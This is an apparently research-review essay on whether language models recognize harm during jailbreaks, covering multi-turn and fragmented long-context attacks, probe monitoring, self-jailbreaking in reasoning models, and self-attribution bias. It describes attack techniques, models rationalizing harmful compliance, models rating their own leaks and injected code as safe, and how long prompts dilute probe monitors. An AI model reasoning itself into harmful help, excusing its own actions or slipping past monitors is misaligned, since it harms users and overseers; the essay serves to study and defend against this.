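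Other work on what models represent as true is also divided. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns against assuming that a model's belief established in one context holds in another. In its example, a role-play prompt about the model's own identity usually seemed to change what the model believed about itself. But Sturgeon and colleagues found little change in the representation of truth even after 32 questions and answers about the life of a historical person. False claims that the person would have believed scored slightly higher relative to other false claims, but not high enough to look true.

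The difference may come from what the context contained. The 32 examples were biographical facts meant to evoke a character, and they did not include arguments for the false claims that the researchers later scored. In the conversations about consciousness and chakras, the model's turns contained claims about the same subject as the questions. A gradual attack is more like these conversations because it builds on the model's earlier replies about the subject of the harmful request.

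Husieva and Alvarez's results give some evidence that the direction representing harm itself changes during a conversation. Directions computed within conversations separated harmful conversations from harmless ones better than directions computed from goals presented alone. But the later messages may also have been more explicit, and the conversation-based directions may have picked up the attacks' style.

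The falling harmful share in Crescendo could mean that the model's harm judgment changed or that the probe needed recalibrating during the attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues can't tell which, because they used the same probe throughout and did not check it on unrelated harmful and harmless items placed inside the same conversations.

### Very long prompts

An attacker can also supply a long context in a single prompt. Many-shot jailbreaks fill the context with examples of the behavior the attacker wants, and their success rate can rise with the number of examples. Other attacks hide the harmful goal in unrelated text.

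Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, measured compliance and, for one model, looked for signs of recognition in its written reasoning. They split 100 harmful requests into fragments, none of which stated the whole goal, and scattered the fragments through the text of books. A neutral final question asked the model to combine the information. As a control, they placed each complete request in the same kind of text. The table gives the average share of safe responses from 15 models:

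| Harmful request | No surrounding text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Split into fragments | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Context length had little effect on average when the request was stated in full, though Gemini 3 Flash's share of safe responses fell from 100% to 55%. Splitting the request into parts had a much larger effect, even without any surrounding text. A model that refuses a complete request may therefore fail to refuse when it has to infer the same goal from the parts.

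Fu and colleagues counted every response except full compliance as safe, so some safe responses may have been incomplete help or failures to notice the request, not refusals. When the researchers placed harmless requests in full inside 64,000 tokens of text, GPT-oss-20b identified only 75% of them. It identified 95% to 100% of harmless requests split into fragments, so difficulty piecing the goal together is unlikely to explain its results on the harmful ones.

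The researchers then examined GPT-oss-20b's reasoning on the split requests at 16,000 tokens, with the model set to three levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Safe response | Complied without recognizing harm | Complied despite a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

When the model complied, its reasoning contained a warning in about 22% of cases at low effort, 45% at medium effort and 43% at high effort. Judging by the written reasoning, then, assuming that the model knew about the harm whenever it complied with this attack would be wrong in more than half of the cases at every level of effort.

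A model may register harm internally without writing a warning in its reasoning, so the reasoning is an incomplete record of what the model recognized. Fu and colleagues published this breakdown for only one context length, so we can't tell from it whether recognition declines as prompts get longer. Their comparison of safe responses suggests that models mainly struggle to recognize a harmful goal that the prompt never states.

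Very long prompts are also a problem for probes that average their readings over many tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested the probes on harmful requests placed among large amounts of code, in prompts that could approach a million tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 50-token request makes up less than 0.006% of the text, so even a strong signal almost disappears from a plain average.

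The simplest averaging probe missed 13.69% of the short attacks but 99.13% of the long ones. A probe that gave more weight to relevant tokens missed 87.88% of the long attacks, but the same type of probe missed only 1.34% after training on long prompts. Another probe, trained only on short prompts, took the highest average over any ten-token window and missed 3.03%. Kramár and colleagues did not measure whether Gemini complied with these prompts, so the figures are not evidence about how the attacks work. But the low miss rates of the better probes show that the harm signal was still present in prompts where a plain average failed to detect it.

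## Does recognition return once the model starts to reason or answer?

A measurement of the model's harm judgment taken just before it answers can soon be out of date, because the model also reads each token it writes. An attacker can disguise a request, but a useful answer usually has to name the materials, the target or the steps. A model that missed the harm in the prompt may therefore recognize it forty tokens into its own answer.

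A claim about in-attack judgment should say when the model made the judgment. Let J<sub>t</sub>(x, a) be 1 if the model judges request x harmful under attack a after writing *t* tokens, including any written reasoning, and 0 otherwise. If J<sub>0</sub> = 1 and the model complies, it recognized the harm before it began. If J<sub>0</sub> = 0 but J<sub>40</sub> = 1, it began without recognizing the harm and continued after recognizing it. A model may also recognize the harm early and then reason itself out of that judgment before it answers. "The model knew and complied anyway" doesn't distinguish these cases, which call for different defenses. A monitor that reads only the prompt will miss harm that the model first recognizes at token 40, but one that reads the answer as the model writes it could still stop the response.

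### Readings from the first words of an answer

Chua and colleagues, who found that PAIR's rewritten prompts lowered the harmfulness reading and CodeAttack's left it near zero, went on to take readings from the answers. They built new directions by averaging hidden states over the first 32 tokens of harmful, benign and refusing answers:

$$v_{\mathrm{harm}}^{\mathrm{ans}} = \mathrm{normalize}(\bar{h}_{\mathrm{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\mathrm{benign}}), \qquad v_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\mathrm{ans}} = \mathrm{normalize}(\bar{h}_{\mathrm{refusing}} - \bar{h}_{\mathrm{harmful}})$$

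The benign answers came from harmless prompts. Because the models refuse plain harmful requests, the researchers got the harmful answers by removing the refusal direction from the hidden states while the models wrote.

In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answers to successful DAN (persona) and PAIR prompts scored high on the harm direction, clustering with answers to plain harmful prompts. Answers to CodeAttack prompts scored only moderately. Chua and colleagues conclude that a model recognizes harmful content while writing it, even when it failed to recognize the harm in the prompt, with PAIR as the clearest example.

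The paper is inconsistent about CodeAttack. One passage separates answers to the attack from benign answers, but a later one groups them together, and the discussion of limitations describes the models as treating both the attack prompt and the answer as fully benign.

The results also give little information about when recognition returns, because the researchers plotted each attack at the token where its reading was highest, and that token differed between attacks. The plot shows how strong the signal becomes, but not whether it appears at the third token or the thirtieth. Picking the highest of many readings also tends to exaggerate the signal.

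Calling this a return assumes that the harm direction from the prompt and the one from the answer measure the same thing. In Qwen, their cosine similarity was only 0.19 at layer 12 and 0.31 at layer 27, so a low reading followed by a high one could partly reflect the switch between directions. Scoring the answer's tokens with the prompt direction as well would show how much of the difference comes from that switch.

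Answers to DAN and PAIR prompts also scored high on the refusal direction, although the models were complying. Chua and colleagues suggest that the refusal signal comes too late to redirect an answer already under way. But the geometry of the two directions would produce some of this signal anyway. The gap between the average harmful and benign answers on the refusal direction is

$$v_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\mathrm{ans}} \cdot (\bar{h}_{\mathrm{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\mathrm{benign}}) = \lVert \bar{h}_{\mathrm{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\mathrm{benign}} \rVert \, \cos(v_{\mathrm{harm}}^{\mathrm{ans}}, v_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\mathrm{ans}})$$

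At layer 27, the cosine between the harm and refusal directions is 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Because it is positive, harmful answers score higher than benign ones on the refusal direction even when the model complies in full. In Qwen especially, a high refusal reading during an answer adds little information beyond a high harm reading.

### Harm or subject matter

A direction that separates harmful from benign answers may track what the text is about. In the paper's examples, the benign answer recommends books on Roman history and the harmful one begins to explain how to make a bomb. The harmful answer also opens by repeating the request, so its first 32 tokens contain words that identify the subject. The weaker reading for CodeAttack also fits this explanation, because an answer written as code contains less ordinary prose about the subject.

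The same positive cosine is some evidence that the harm direction tracks more than topic. It implies that refusals score higher on this direction, on average, than the harmful answers do. A stock refusal names no materials and gives no steps, so its score must reflect something besides the subject of its own words. That could be the harmful request earlier in the context or the distinctive style of refusals.

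A researcher could settle whether the direction tracks harm or only the subject by having the model read two matched answers about explosives, each after the same attack prompt. The answers would share an opening, length and format, but one would give usable assembly instructions and the other would explain how inspectors detect a device. If only the instructions scored high, the direction would be tracking harm, whereas high scores for both would mean it was tracking the subject. The test should include pairs written as code, because the evidence there is weakest.

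Bullwinkel and colleagues' readings after Crescendo conversations suggest that the signal doesn't always return, even when the model gives a harmful answer in plain words. Chua and colleagues took readings from answers only in single-prompt attacks.

Their training experiments test whether an answer-side signal is useful in practice. They trained some models to link the harm and refusal directions only on the prompt's tokens, and others only on the answer's. If CodeAttack's harm registers mainly in the answer, the answer-side link should help more. It did in Llama, where the average harmfulness of answers to CodeAttack, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.35 to 0.22 with the answer-side link and to 0.27 with the prompt-side link. In Qwen, the prompt-side link helped more, lowering average harmfulness from 0.42 to 0.27, while the answer-side link lowered it to 0.33. The models also trained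 on refusal examples, and these are single runs, so the comparison is weak evidence about where recognition occurs.

### When the model reasons its way to an answer

A model that reasons before it answers can come to recognize a request as harmful while reasoning, but it can also lose that recognition. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied nine such models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including DeepSeek's distilled models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and the s1 series. They used 313 plainly harmful requests without any attack. The ordinary chat models that the reasoning models were built on gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time.

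In many of these failures, the model itself came up with the kind of excuse that a persuasion attack normally provides. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model noted the problem and then supposed that the user was a security professional testing defenses. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

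In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. This figure partly follows from how self-jailbreaking was defined. GPT-5 searched the reasoning for excuses, and its instructions defined self-jailbreaking as when a model clearly understands that a request is harmful and rationalizes helping anyway. The 85% therefore describes cases selected for signs of recognition and isn't an estimate for harmful answers in general.

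To see whether the harm reading changed along the way, Yong and Bach needed a direction that they could apply to each sentence. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same 100 questions under opposite instructions, either to classify every request as unsafe or to classify every request as safe. They kept the answers that followed the instruction and subtracted the average hidden states at each layer. They then applied this direction to s1.1-7B, a reasoning model built from the same Qwen model, at the last token of each sentence:

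$$s_{\ell} = \frac{\langle h_{\ell}, v_{\ell} \rangle}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

Here *v*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the direction at layer *ℓ*, and *V* joins the directions from all layers into one vector. The researchers averaged the change in this score over the layers.

Across 102 hand-checked cases, a sentence that made an excuse lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9 on average and raised a separate compliance score by 3.1. The researchers also had the model generate a different sentence from the same point in its reasoning, repeating this until GPT-5 no longer detected an excuse. These replacements changed perceived harmfulness by only 0.1 and compliance by −0.2. Because the earlier reasoning was identical, the excuse itself must account for the difference. All six kinds of excuse lowered perceived harmfulness, from 1.9 for speculating about legal exceptions to 4.1 for assuming that the user meant well.

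Using the same questions on both sides controls for subject far better than comparing questions about bombs with questions about Roman history. But the model was told to give a different verdict on each side, so the direction may reflect the expected verdict instead of the model's own assessment. Lampinen and colleagues encountered this problem with factuality on "opposite day". A sentence about a curious student may also lower the score just because it sounds innocent. Yong and Bach could check this with replacement sentences that mention students or stories without using them to excuse the request.

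The drop also doesn't show that the model ended up judging the request harmless, because the level of the score depends on how the researchers built the direction. Before any reasoning, the harmful requests scored as safe with a direction built from answer tokens, but as strongly unsafe with one built from prompt tokens. In the reasoning trace that the researchers plotted, the score dropped similarly after excuses with both versions, so a rise or fall in the score is more trustworthy than its sign.

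Yong and Bach then added the harmfulness direction to the hidden states just after an excuse. The model refused more often as they increased the strength, which suggests that restoring the harm signal at that point can still lead to a refusal. If so, "it recognized the harm and complied anyway" may describe the model more accurately early in a reasoning trace than later on.

### A drop at the end of the reasoning

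Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. They trained a probe to predict from a hidden state whether a model would refuse, and ran it on every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models with weak safety training, the refusal score rose, levelled off and then fell abruptly at the last few tokens, which are the fixed template tokens that close the reasoning section. Models that did well on safety tests, such as Phi-4-reasoning, showed little or no drop, and in some the score rose at the end.

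Yin and colleagues infer from the plateau that the model recognizes the harm, since the scores there resemble those of well-aligned models. But they trained the probe to detect refusal, using refusals of harmful AdvBench requests and ordinary answers to harmless UltraChat prompts, so either refusal or harmful content could produce a high score. They also trained it on the final token of each example and then applied it throughout the reasoning, where hidden states may encode other things.

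The drop could partly reflect this change of position. Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at the template tokens after a prompt group by whether the model refuses. If the same is true of these template tokens, the probe may respond to harm on the plateau and to refusal at the drop. But the template tokens alone can't explain the drop, because the safer models also write them.

The researchers measured how much each attention head contributed to the refusal score at those tokens to find what caused the drop, and found that a small number of heads lowered the score. Disabling 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%, so the models evidently still had the information they needed to refuse. This fits the explanation that the models recognized the harm but something outweighed that recognition or blocked its effect. However, the reported tests used harmful requests, and disabling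 the heads might also make a model refuse harmless ones.

The two studies disagree about timing. Yong and Bach's compliance score rose with each excuse during the reasoning, whereas Yin and colleagues' refusal score stayed level until the end. The studies used different models and instruments, but averaging may also help explain the disagreement. Yin and colleagues rescaled traces of different lengths to a 0–100 scale. If excuses came at different points in different traces, averaging would mostly hide any short drops in the refusal score, but it would preserve a drop at the final tokens because those line up in every trace.

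### What written reasoning can prove

Words in a reasoning trace are easier to collect than hidden states, and *Self-Guard* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used them to measure what it calls the gap between awareness and compliance in Qwen3 models, where "compliance" means following safety rules by refusing. The paper reports both as probabilities, but they are shares of outputs, not probabilities the model assigned. Awareness is the share of traces that contain at least one of 19 words or phrases, such as "illegal" or "harmful". Compliance is the share of final answers that a judge did not count as successful attacks. Because a word counts toward awareness wherever it appears in the trace, and compliance is judged only from the final answer, the gap can't show whether the model mentioned a risk before or after it settled on helping.

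Keyword matching is also an imprecise test of awareness. It would count "This isn't harmful" as awareness, and it might count "incorrect" in a remark about arithmetic. Two annotators checked samples and largely agreed with each other, but that doesn't show how often the keywords identified awareness correctly.

The problem is worst when a safety reminder surrounds the request. Awareness looked highest there, and was nearly perfect, but the reminder itself contains "harmful" and "misleading", both of which are on the list. In the paper's example, the model reasons that it should not spread "harmful or misleading info", which closely repeats the reminder. The model may therefore be repeating an instruction rather than judging the request.

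The results for Qwen3-14B show how often the final answers were safe:

| Requests | No defense | Safety reminder | Reminder and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 62.0% | 93.2% | 97.0% |
| SORRY-Bench | 54.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 66.9% | 93.7% | 95.2% |
| FORTRESS | 52.8% | 85.6% | 88.8% |

The steering strengthens the reminder's effect by adding the average shift in hidden states that the reminder produces. Zheng and colleagues describe the gap as especially large under adversarial attack. But if awareness with the reminder was close to 100% throughout, the gap was largest on SORRY-Bench, which they class as ordinary harmful requests, and smallest on the WildJailbreak attacks.

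They also calculated a true token probability by adding up, each time the model wrote a listed risk word, the probabilities of all next tokens on a list of refusal words. This measurement is tied to a precise point in the output, but the refusal list includes "so", "therefore" and "thus", any of which can introduce a decision to help. Steering raised the probability in every model and test set. That shows a change in the likely next word, which is only indirect evidence of a stronger tendency to refuse.

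Even with better detection, a trace would be limited evidence of what the model recognized and when. When a model writes in its own voice that a request is dangerous, that is good evidence that it recognizes the danger at that point. It is weaker evidence that the model recognized the danger when it finished reading the prompt, because working through the request may have produced the recognition. The recognition may also fade before the answer, as the falling scores after excuses suggest. And if the model is playing a villain, as in *Knowing-but-Doing*, the warning may express the character's judgment rather than the model's.

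A trace that mentions no risk proves much less than one that mentions risk. Chua and colleagues' models wrote no reasoning, yet many of their answers gave high harm readings. Yong and Bach capped reasoning at 500 tokens, so some traces may have ended before a warning appeared.

A trace may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Yin and colleagues cite earlier studies that raise this concern as their reason for probing hidden states. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 added examples of safety reasoning. The retrained model refused more than 95% of the harmful requests, but about 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse for helping. So finding an excuse before a harmful answer isn't enough to show that the excuse caused the answer.

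What a model writes in its reasoning can affect what it does. When Yong and Bach copied excuses from s1.1-7B's reasoning into harmful prompts, the original Qwen model and models from other families complied. Yin and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short made refusal more common. To learn whether a particular warning or excuse mattered, a researcher would have to replace that sentence and let the model finish. Yong and Bach made such replacements, but they compared changes in internal scores, not how often the model then refused.

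## Does a model judge its own answer more leniently in the same conversation?

The simplest way to find out how a model judges its own harmful answer is to ask it in the next message. If it calls the answer harmless, it may have missed the harm, or it may be judging its own words more leniently than it would judge the same words from someone else. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured this leniency in *Self-Attribution Bias* by keeping the model's action fixed and changing where they asked about it.

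### The same action, judged in different places

The models wrote code or acted through tools such as email, then rated how correct or how risky each action was on a ten-point scale. The researchers compared these formats:

| Format | Where the action appears | When the model rates it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | In a user's message, normally with no author named | At the start of a new conversation |
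| Later turn | In an earlier turn of the model's own | When the user asks a follow-up question |
| Same turn | In the response the model is writing | Right after the action, in the same response |

Self-attribution bias is a shift toward a more favorable rating when the action appears to be the model's own. For action *i*, the shift is

$$\Delta_i = r_i^{\mathrm{self}} - r_i^{\mathrm{fresh}}$$

where *r* is the rating. Leniency makes Δ positive for ratings of correctness and negative for ratings of risk.

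An action is on-policy if the model that rates it also produced it, and off-policy if it came from another model or a person. Researchers can prefill an off-policy action, inserting it into the model's earlier turn as if the model had written it. Authorship is explicit when the prompt states who produced the action, and implicit when only the action's place in the conversation suggests it.

The coding tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests for whether a proposed code change, or patch, works. For the risk ratings, Khullar and colleagues planted code comments that encouraged unsafe behavior, a form of attack called prompt injection. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the comments. In some computer-use tasks, models dealt with phishing emails and malware warnings. In others, they handled a company's email under threat of replacement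 and could leak confidential documents. The paper gives the number of models as ten but lists eleven, all from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### How far the ratings moved

The researchers used AUROC, which Husieva and Alvarez applied to conversations, to test whether the ratings still separated good patches from bad ones. Here, AUROC is the chance that a patch passing its tests gets a higher rating than one that fails, with ties counting as half.

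When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in the fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. This means it rated a failing patch above a passing one in about 1 pair in 100 in the fresh context and about 11 in 100 in the same turn. The AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones. A uniform rise would not have changed it.

The 0.99 is surprisingly high. In an online discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, a reader noticed that almost all the other models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, and wondered how much the ratings track quality.

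In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a prompt injection when the patch appeared to be its own. Every patch in this test was insecure, so the result can't show whether the model also approved safe patches more often. If it did, the model may still have been able to tell safe code from unsafe, but become more willing to approve any patch that appeared to be its own.

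Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 for risk in the fresh context, but 0 when the same leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were 5 to 10 times less common, so random variation probably doesn't explain the difference. However, the researchers excluded some computer-use cases in which the model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action or substituted a safer one. The model may have recognized the harm most clearly in those cases, so excluding them could make its ratings look more lenient than they were overall.

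When the researchers varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could spend on reasoning before it rated insecure code, its leniency did not change consistently.

The bias was mostly confined to a model's own work. In both coding tasks, ratings shifted most when the same model had written and rated the patch, and often barely moved when another model had written it. The AUROC figures are weaker evidence for this. They stayed at 0.99 in the later-turn and same-turn formats when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, but that comparison changes which model is judging as well as whether the judge wrote the patches.

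Judgments of harm are less consistent when the model didn't produce the action. In an earlier workshop paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, models made to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. But when Khullar and colleagues inserted essays about ethical dilemmas as the model's own work, only three of ten models became more lenient on average. The shifts ranged from 0.74 points toward leniency in Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points toward severity in Gemma 3 27B. When models wrote stories about such dilemmas themselves, they again tended to be most lenient toward their own.

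### Why position might matter

Telling a model that it wrote something had little effect on its rating. In a fresh context, the average rating of the same insecure patches usually varied by no more than half a point out of ten depending on whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, appear to contradict this. They asked ten newer models to rate sets of story elements, such as characters and events, that models had picked from a shared list. Labeling a set "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its average rating from about 4.5 to 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, whichever model had picked it. That is about 7% of the scale's range, close to the 5% that half a point out of ten represents. Labels may have a small effect in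 both studies, which looks negligible in one of them only because the effect of position is much larger.

The same reader discussion also suggested that the ratings might change because the content is in the context twice. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, using errors in mathematics and logic. They planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning, then repeated it word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in a memory block. In every case, they gave the model the same instruction to check its reasoning. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected 16.7% of the wrong claims when they appeared only in its own reasoning and 70.0% when the memory block repeated them. Repeating the claim inside the reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The label on the repeated text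 therefore explains much more of this effect than the repetition does.

Chen and colleagues also found that a model often works out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. It may have the information to reject the claim but fail to treat its own reasoning as something to criticize. If the same happens with harm, a model that doesn't object to its own answer may still have recognized what was wrong with it. The comparison is loose, because these models had to find the error themselves, whereas Khullar and colleagues pointed to the action and asked for a rating. Chen and colleagues also selected problems on which the models had already failed to correct the error unprompted, so their percentages don't describe ordinary use. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a similar blind spot in most of the models it tested, and confirms it on errors the models made themselves.

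A pull toward consistency could also produce leniency. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then let them answer again after advice from a supposed second model. Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. A neutral follow-up question about harm may therefore lead a model to defend its answer, while an accusatory one may make it give way, regardless of what it had recognized before.

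Consistency alone doesn't explain why the bias shrinks when another model wrote the text. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models recognize their own answers in some way. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give this some support in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They inserted passages into models' turns that argued against the models' usual preferences, such as preferring small-studio video games to blockbusters. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these passages as not its own, depending on where they were inserted, and never made this judgment about text it had written. Differences in style mainly affected whether a model noticed the insertion. This may be why Chen and colleagues found a strong effect with claims that the models hadn't written, since a one-line arithmetic error has little style for a model to recognize as different from its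 own.

Authorship may also matter less than the rest of the conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compared reviews of a model's work in the session that produced it with reviews in separate sessions. Reviewing twice in the original session didn't help, and the share of reported problems that were real fell from 26.2% to 21.0%. But showing a reviewer the instruction that had led to the work didn't help either. That reviewer's F1 score, which combines the share of problems it finds with the share of its reports that are right, was 23.8%, compared with 27.1% for a review in the original session. The difference is untested and the two setups also differed in other ways, so this is only a hint that the original instruction, which in a jailbreak is the attack, can bias a judge that did not write the work.

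### What this means for jailbreaks

The fall from 9 or 10 to 0 is a clear case of a judgment not carrying over. If *y* is the leaked document and the email that sends it, then J(*y*, fresh) = 1 and J(*y*, later turn) = 0 for any sensible cutoff, although *y* is the same. The question's position in the conversation can be enough to change a harm verdict, even without a persona or suffix.

The size of this effect under a jailbreak is unknown. Most of the actions that Khullar and colleagues studied did not come from jailbreaks, and the conversations were short. Their closest cases were prompt injections, in which an attacker's text had led the model to write insecure code. In *ADVERSA* (2026), models scored their own and other models' replies in jailbreak conversations, but 15 conversations were too few to establish any difference. The study also compared different judges, rather than the same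 judge asked inside and outside the conversation.

The evidence also concerns how models judge their own actions more than how they judge users' requests. The request is in the user's message in every format, so a model that judges it before answering is not judging its own work. Once the model has complied, calling the request harmful would also criticize its answer. Leniency toward the answer might then extend to the request, but these studies do not test that.

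An experiment could extend the comparison by taking harmful answers that a model wrote under a jailbreak and varying both the answer's position and the presence of the attack. These risk ratings are invented to show how it would work:

| Where the answer appears | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| In a user's message | 9 | 7 |
| In the model's own turn | 6 | 3 |

In the bottom-left cell, a plain request replaces the attack, and the answer follows it as the model's own turn. Comparing just two conditions, the answer alone in a fresh conversation and a follow-up question in the attacked one, gives a drop from 9 to 3. This comparison alone doesn't show that the attack caused the whole drop, because moving the answer into the model's turn accounts for four of the six points when the attack is present throughout. The top row isn't a perfect control, though, since the attack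 text may act differently when a user quotes it than when the model is following it.

The model must have written the answers itself, because inserted ones could hide the bias. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of inserted transcripts in which an assistant took seriously misaligned actions, and a model that disowns an answer is less likely to judge it leniently. The experiment also needs harmless answers that the model wrote to matched benign requests under the same attack. The researcher could then calculate an AUROC in each cell to see whether the model still distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones.

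Until someone runs such a test, a model's verdict on its own answer after complying is more informative if it calls the answer harmful. Any leniency would have pushed it the other way, so the verdict is fairly good evidence that the model recognizes the harm at that point, provided that the question didn't pressure it into agreeing. It may still have recognized the harm only by reading what it wrote. If the model calls its answer harmless, the verdict could reflect missed harm, the influence of the attack or leniency toward its own act, and a single question can't separate these explanations.

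Asking a model the same question before, during and after its answer would help show whether it recognized the harm. If it calls the request harmful beforehand but its answer harmless afterwards, it did not simply fail to recognize the harm, although someone who asked only at the end would have concluded that it did.

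## How can recognition be measured inside the attack itself?

A researcher can ask the model to judge harm while the attack is still in its context, or read its hidden states during the attack. Asking produces an explicit answer, but the question adds text that may change the judgment being measured. Reading hidden states avoids this, but the researcher then has to establish what the readings mean.

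### Where to put the question

A researcher can ask the model about harm after a role-play's final, harmful request but before the model responds to it. At that point, the model has not yet written an answer that it might defend. But the question and the model's verdict may lead it to refuse a request that it would otherwise have fulfilled. The researcher therefore can't observe how the model would have responded without the question, which is the behavior the verdict was meant to explain.

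Asking the model about harm after it has answered doesn't affect the answer. But by then the model has read its own harmful text, which may have revealed the harm, and self-attribution bias may make its judgment more lenient.

A researcher can get an early verdict without disturbing the answer by forking the conversation. The researcher duplicates the conversation just before the answer, adds the question to the copy to get a verdict from the same starting point, and lets the original continue unchanged to show what the model does under attack. Further copies, made 40 tokens into the answer or at its end, give verdicts for later values of *t* in J<sub>t</sub>(x, a).

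Later text can't change earlier hidden states, so adding a question at the end of the copy leaves the attack's hidden states as they are in the original. The question's tokens draw on those states through attention. A correct verdict therefore shows that the attacked conversation still held the information needed to judge the request, but not that the model was using that information when it prepared its answer.

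The researcher must also choose where to put the question in the chat template. Inside the user's message, it reads as another instruction from the attacker. In a new user turn, it has to follow a reply from the model, which the researcher must write or leave empty. In the model's own turn, it looks like the model's second thought. These placements could easily produce different verdicts, so a study should state which one it used.

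### Free replies and probabilities

A model under attack may ignore a question about harm, answer it in character or reply with a lecture that is hard to score. Instead of reading a free reply, the researcher can compare how likely the model is to write "yes" or "no" as its next token:

$$s = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

This gives a score for every conversation and can show a partial change that a one-word answer would hide. But many jailbreaks push a model to agree, for example by telling it to open with an affirmative phrase, and that push will look like recognition if "yes" means harmful.

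Asking the question both ways helps to correct for this. Suppose the score has a part *m* that depends on the model's judgment of harm, and a part *b* that favors "yes" whatever the question is. Then "Is this harmful?" and "Is this harmless?" give

$$s_1 = m + b, \qquad s_2 = -m + b, \qquad m = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{2}$$

If the two scores are 3 and 1, the model favors "yes" on both questions, so its answers label the request both harmful and harmless. The correction gives *m* = 1 and *b* = 2, which indicates a modest lean toward harmful and a stronger lean toward agreeing. The method assumes that the attack pushes the model toward "yes" equally on both questions, which may be only roughly true.

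A model may also favor whichever option it read last. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a two-option question to study whether a model took its situation for a test or for real use, and averaged the score differences across both orders of the options to offset this bias.

### Asking with and without the role

In a role-play attack, a researcher can fork the conversation and ask for a verdict in both copies, but first tell the model to leave its role in one of them. If both verdicts are "harmful", the role isn't hiding the model's judgment. If the verdict is "harmful" only after the instruction to leave the role, the model may have answered in character in the other copy, or the instruction may have removed enough of the attack for the model to recognize the harm again.

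The answers to some questions depend less on which character the model is playing. For example, Kabir and Tiganj's self-audit asked how strongly a safe assistant should refuse a request. A model can answer that in character without giving the character's own opinion of the request, although it could still answer falsely to stay in character.

### The reply-inversion task

If a researcher asks whether a model should help with a request and it writes "No", the word may express a judgment of harm or just a habit of refusing. Zhao and colleagues designed their reply-inversion task to separate the two. The prompt places a request after the words "User wants to", then asks whether it could cause harm. The model should write "Certainly", which normally opens a helpful answer, if the request could cause harm, and "No", which normally opens a refusal, if it could not.

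The researchers then shifted the hidden states along the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction. These are the results for Qwen2-7B:

| Request | Correct answer | Change to the hidden states | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Add the harmfulness direction | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | "No" | Add the refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Shifts to "No" |
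| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtract the refusal direction | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

If the refusal direction encoded the judgment of harm, adding it to a harmless request should also have produced "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama-3-8B and with other wordings of the question.

The researchers applied the two edits to different sets of tokens, which weakens the comparison. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every input token, including the last ones before the reply. At those last tokens, it may just make the answer "No" more likely, whatever the model has judged. The harmfulness result is more informative, because the model must have drawn on the edited states of the request to reach its new verdict.

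Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", which in this task means harmful. Since many jailbreaks lower the refusal signal, they could raise the number of "harmful" verdicts without any judgment of harm. Asking the question both ways would help expose this.

The effect of the edits also depended on the kind of harm. For requests involving hate, harassment and violence, subtracting a harmfulness direction built from the same category changed Qwen2's verdict to "No" in 100% of cases. A direction built from political campaigning did so in 32%, and the average direction over all categories in 52%.

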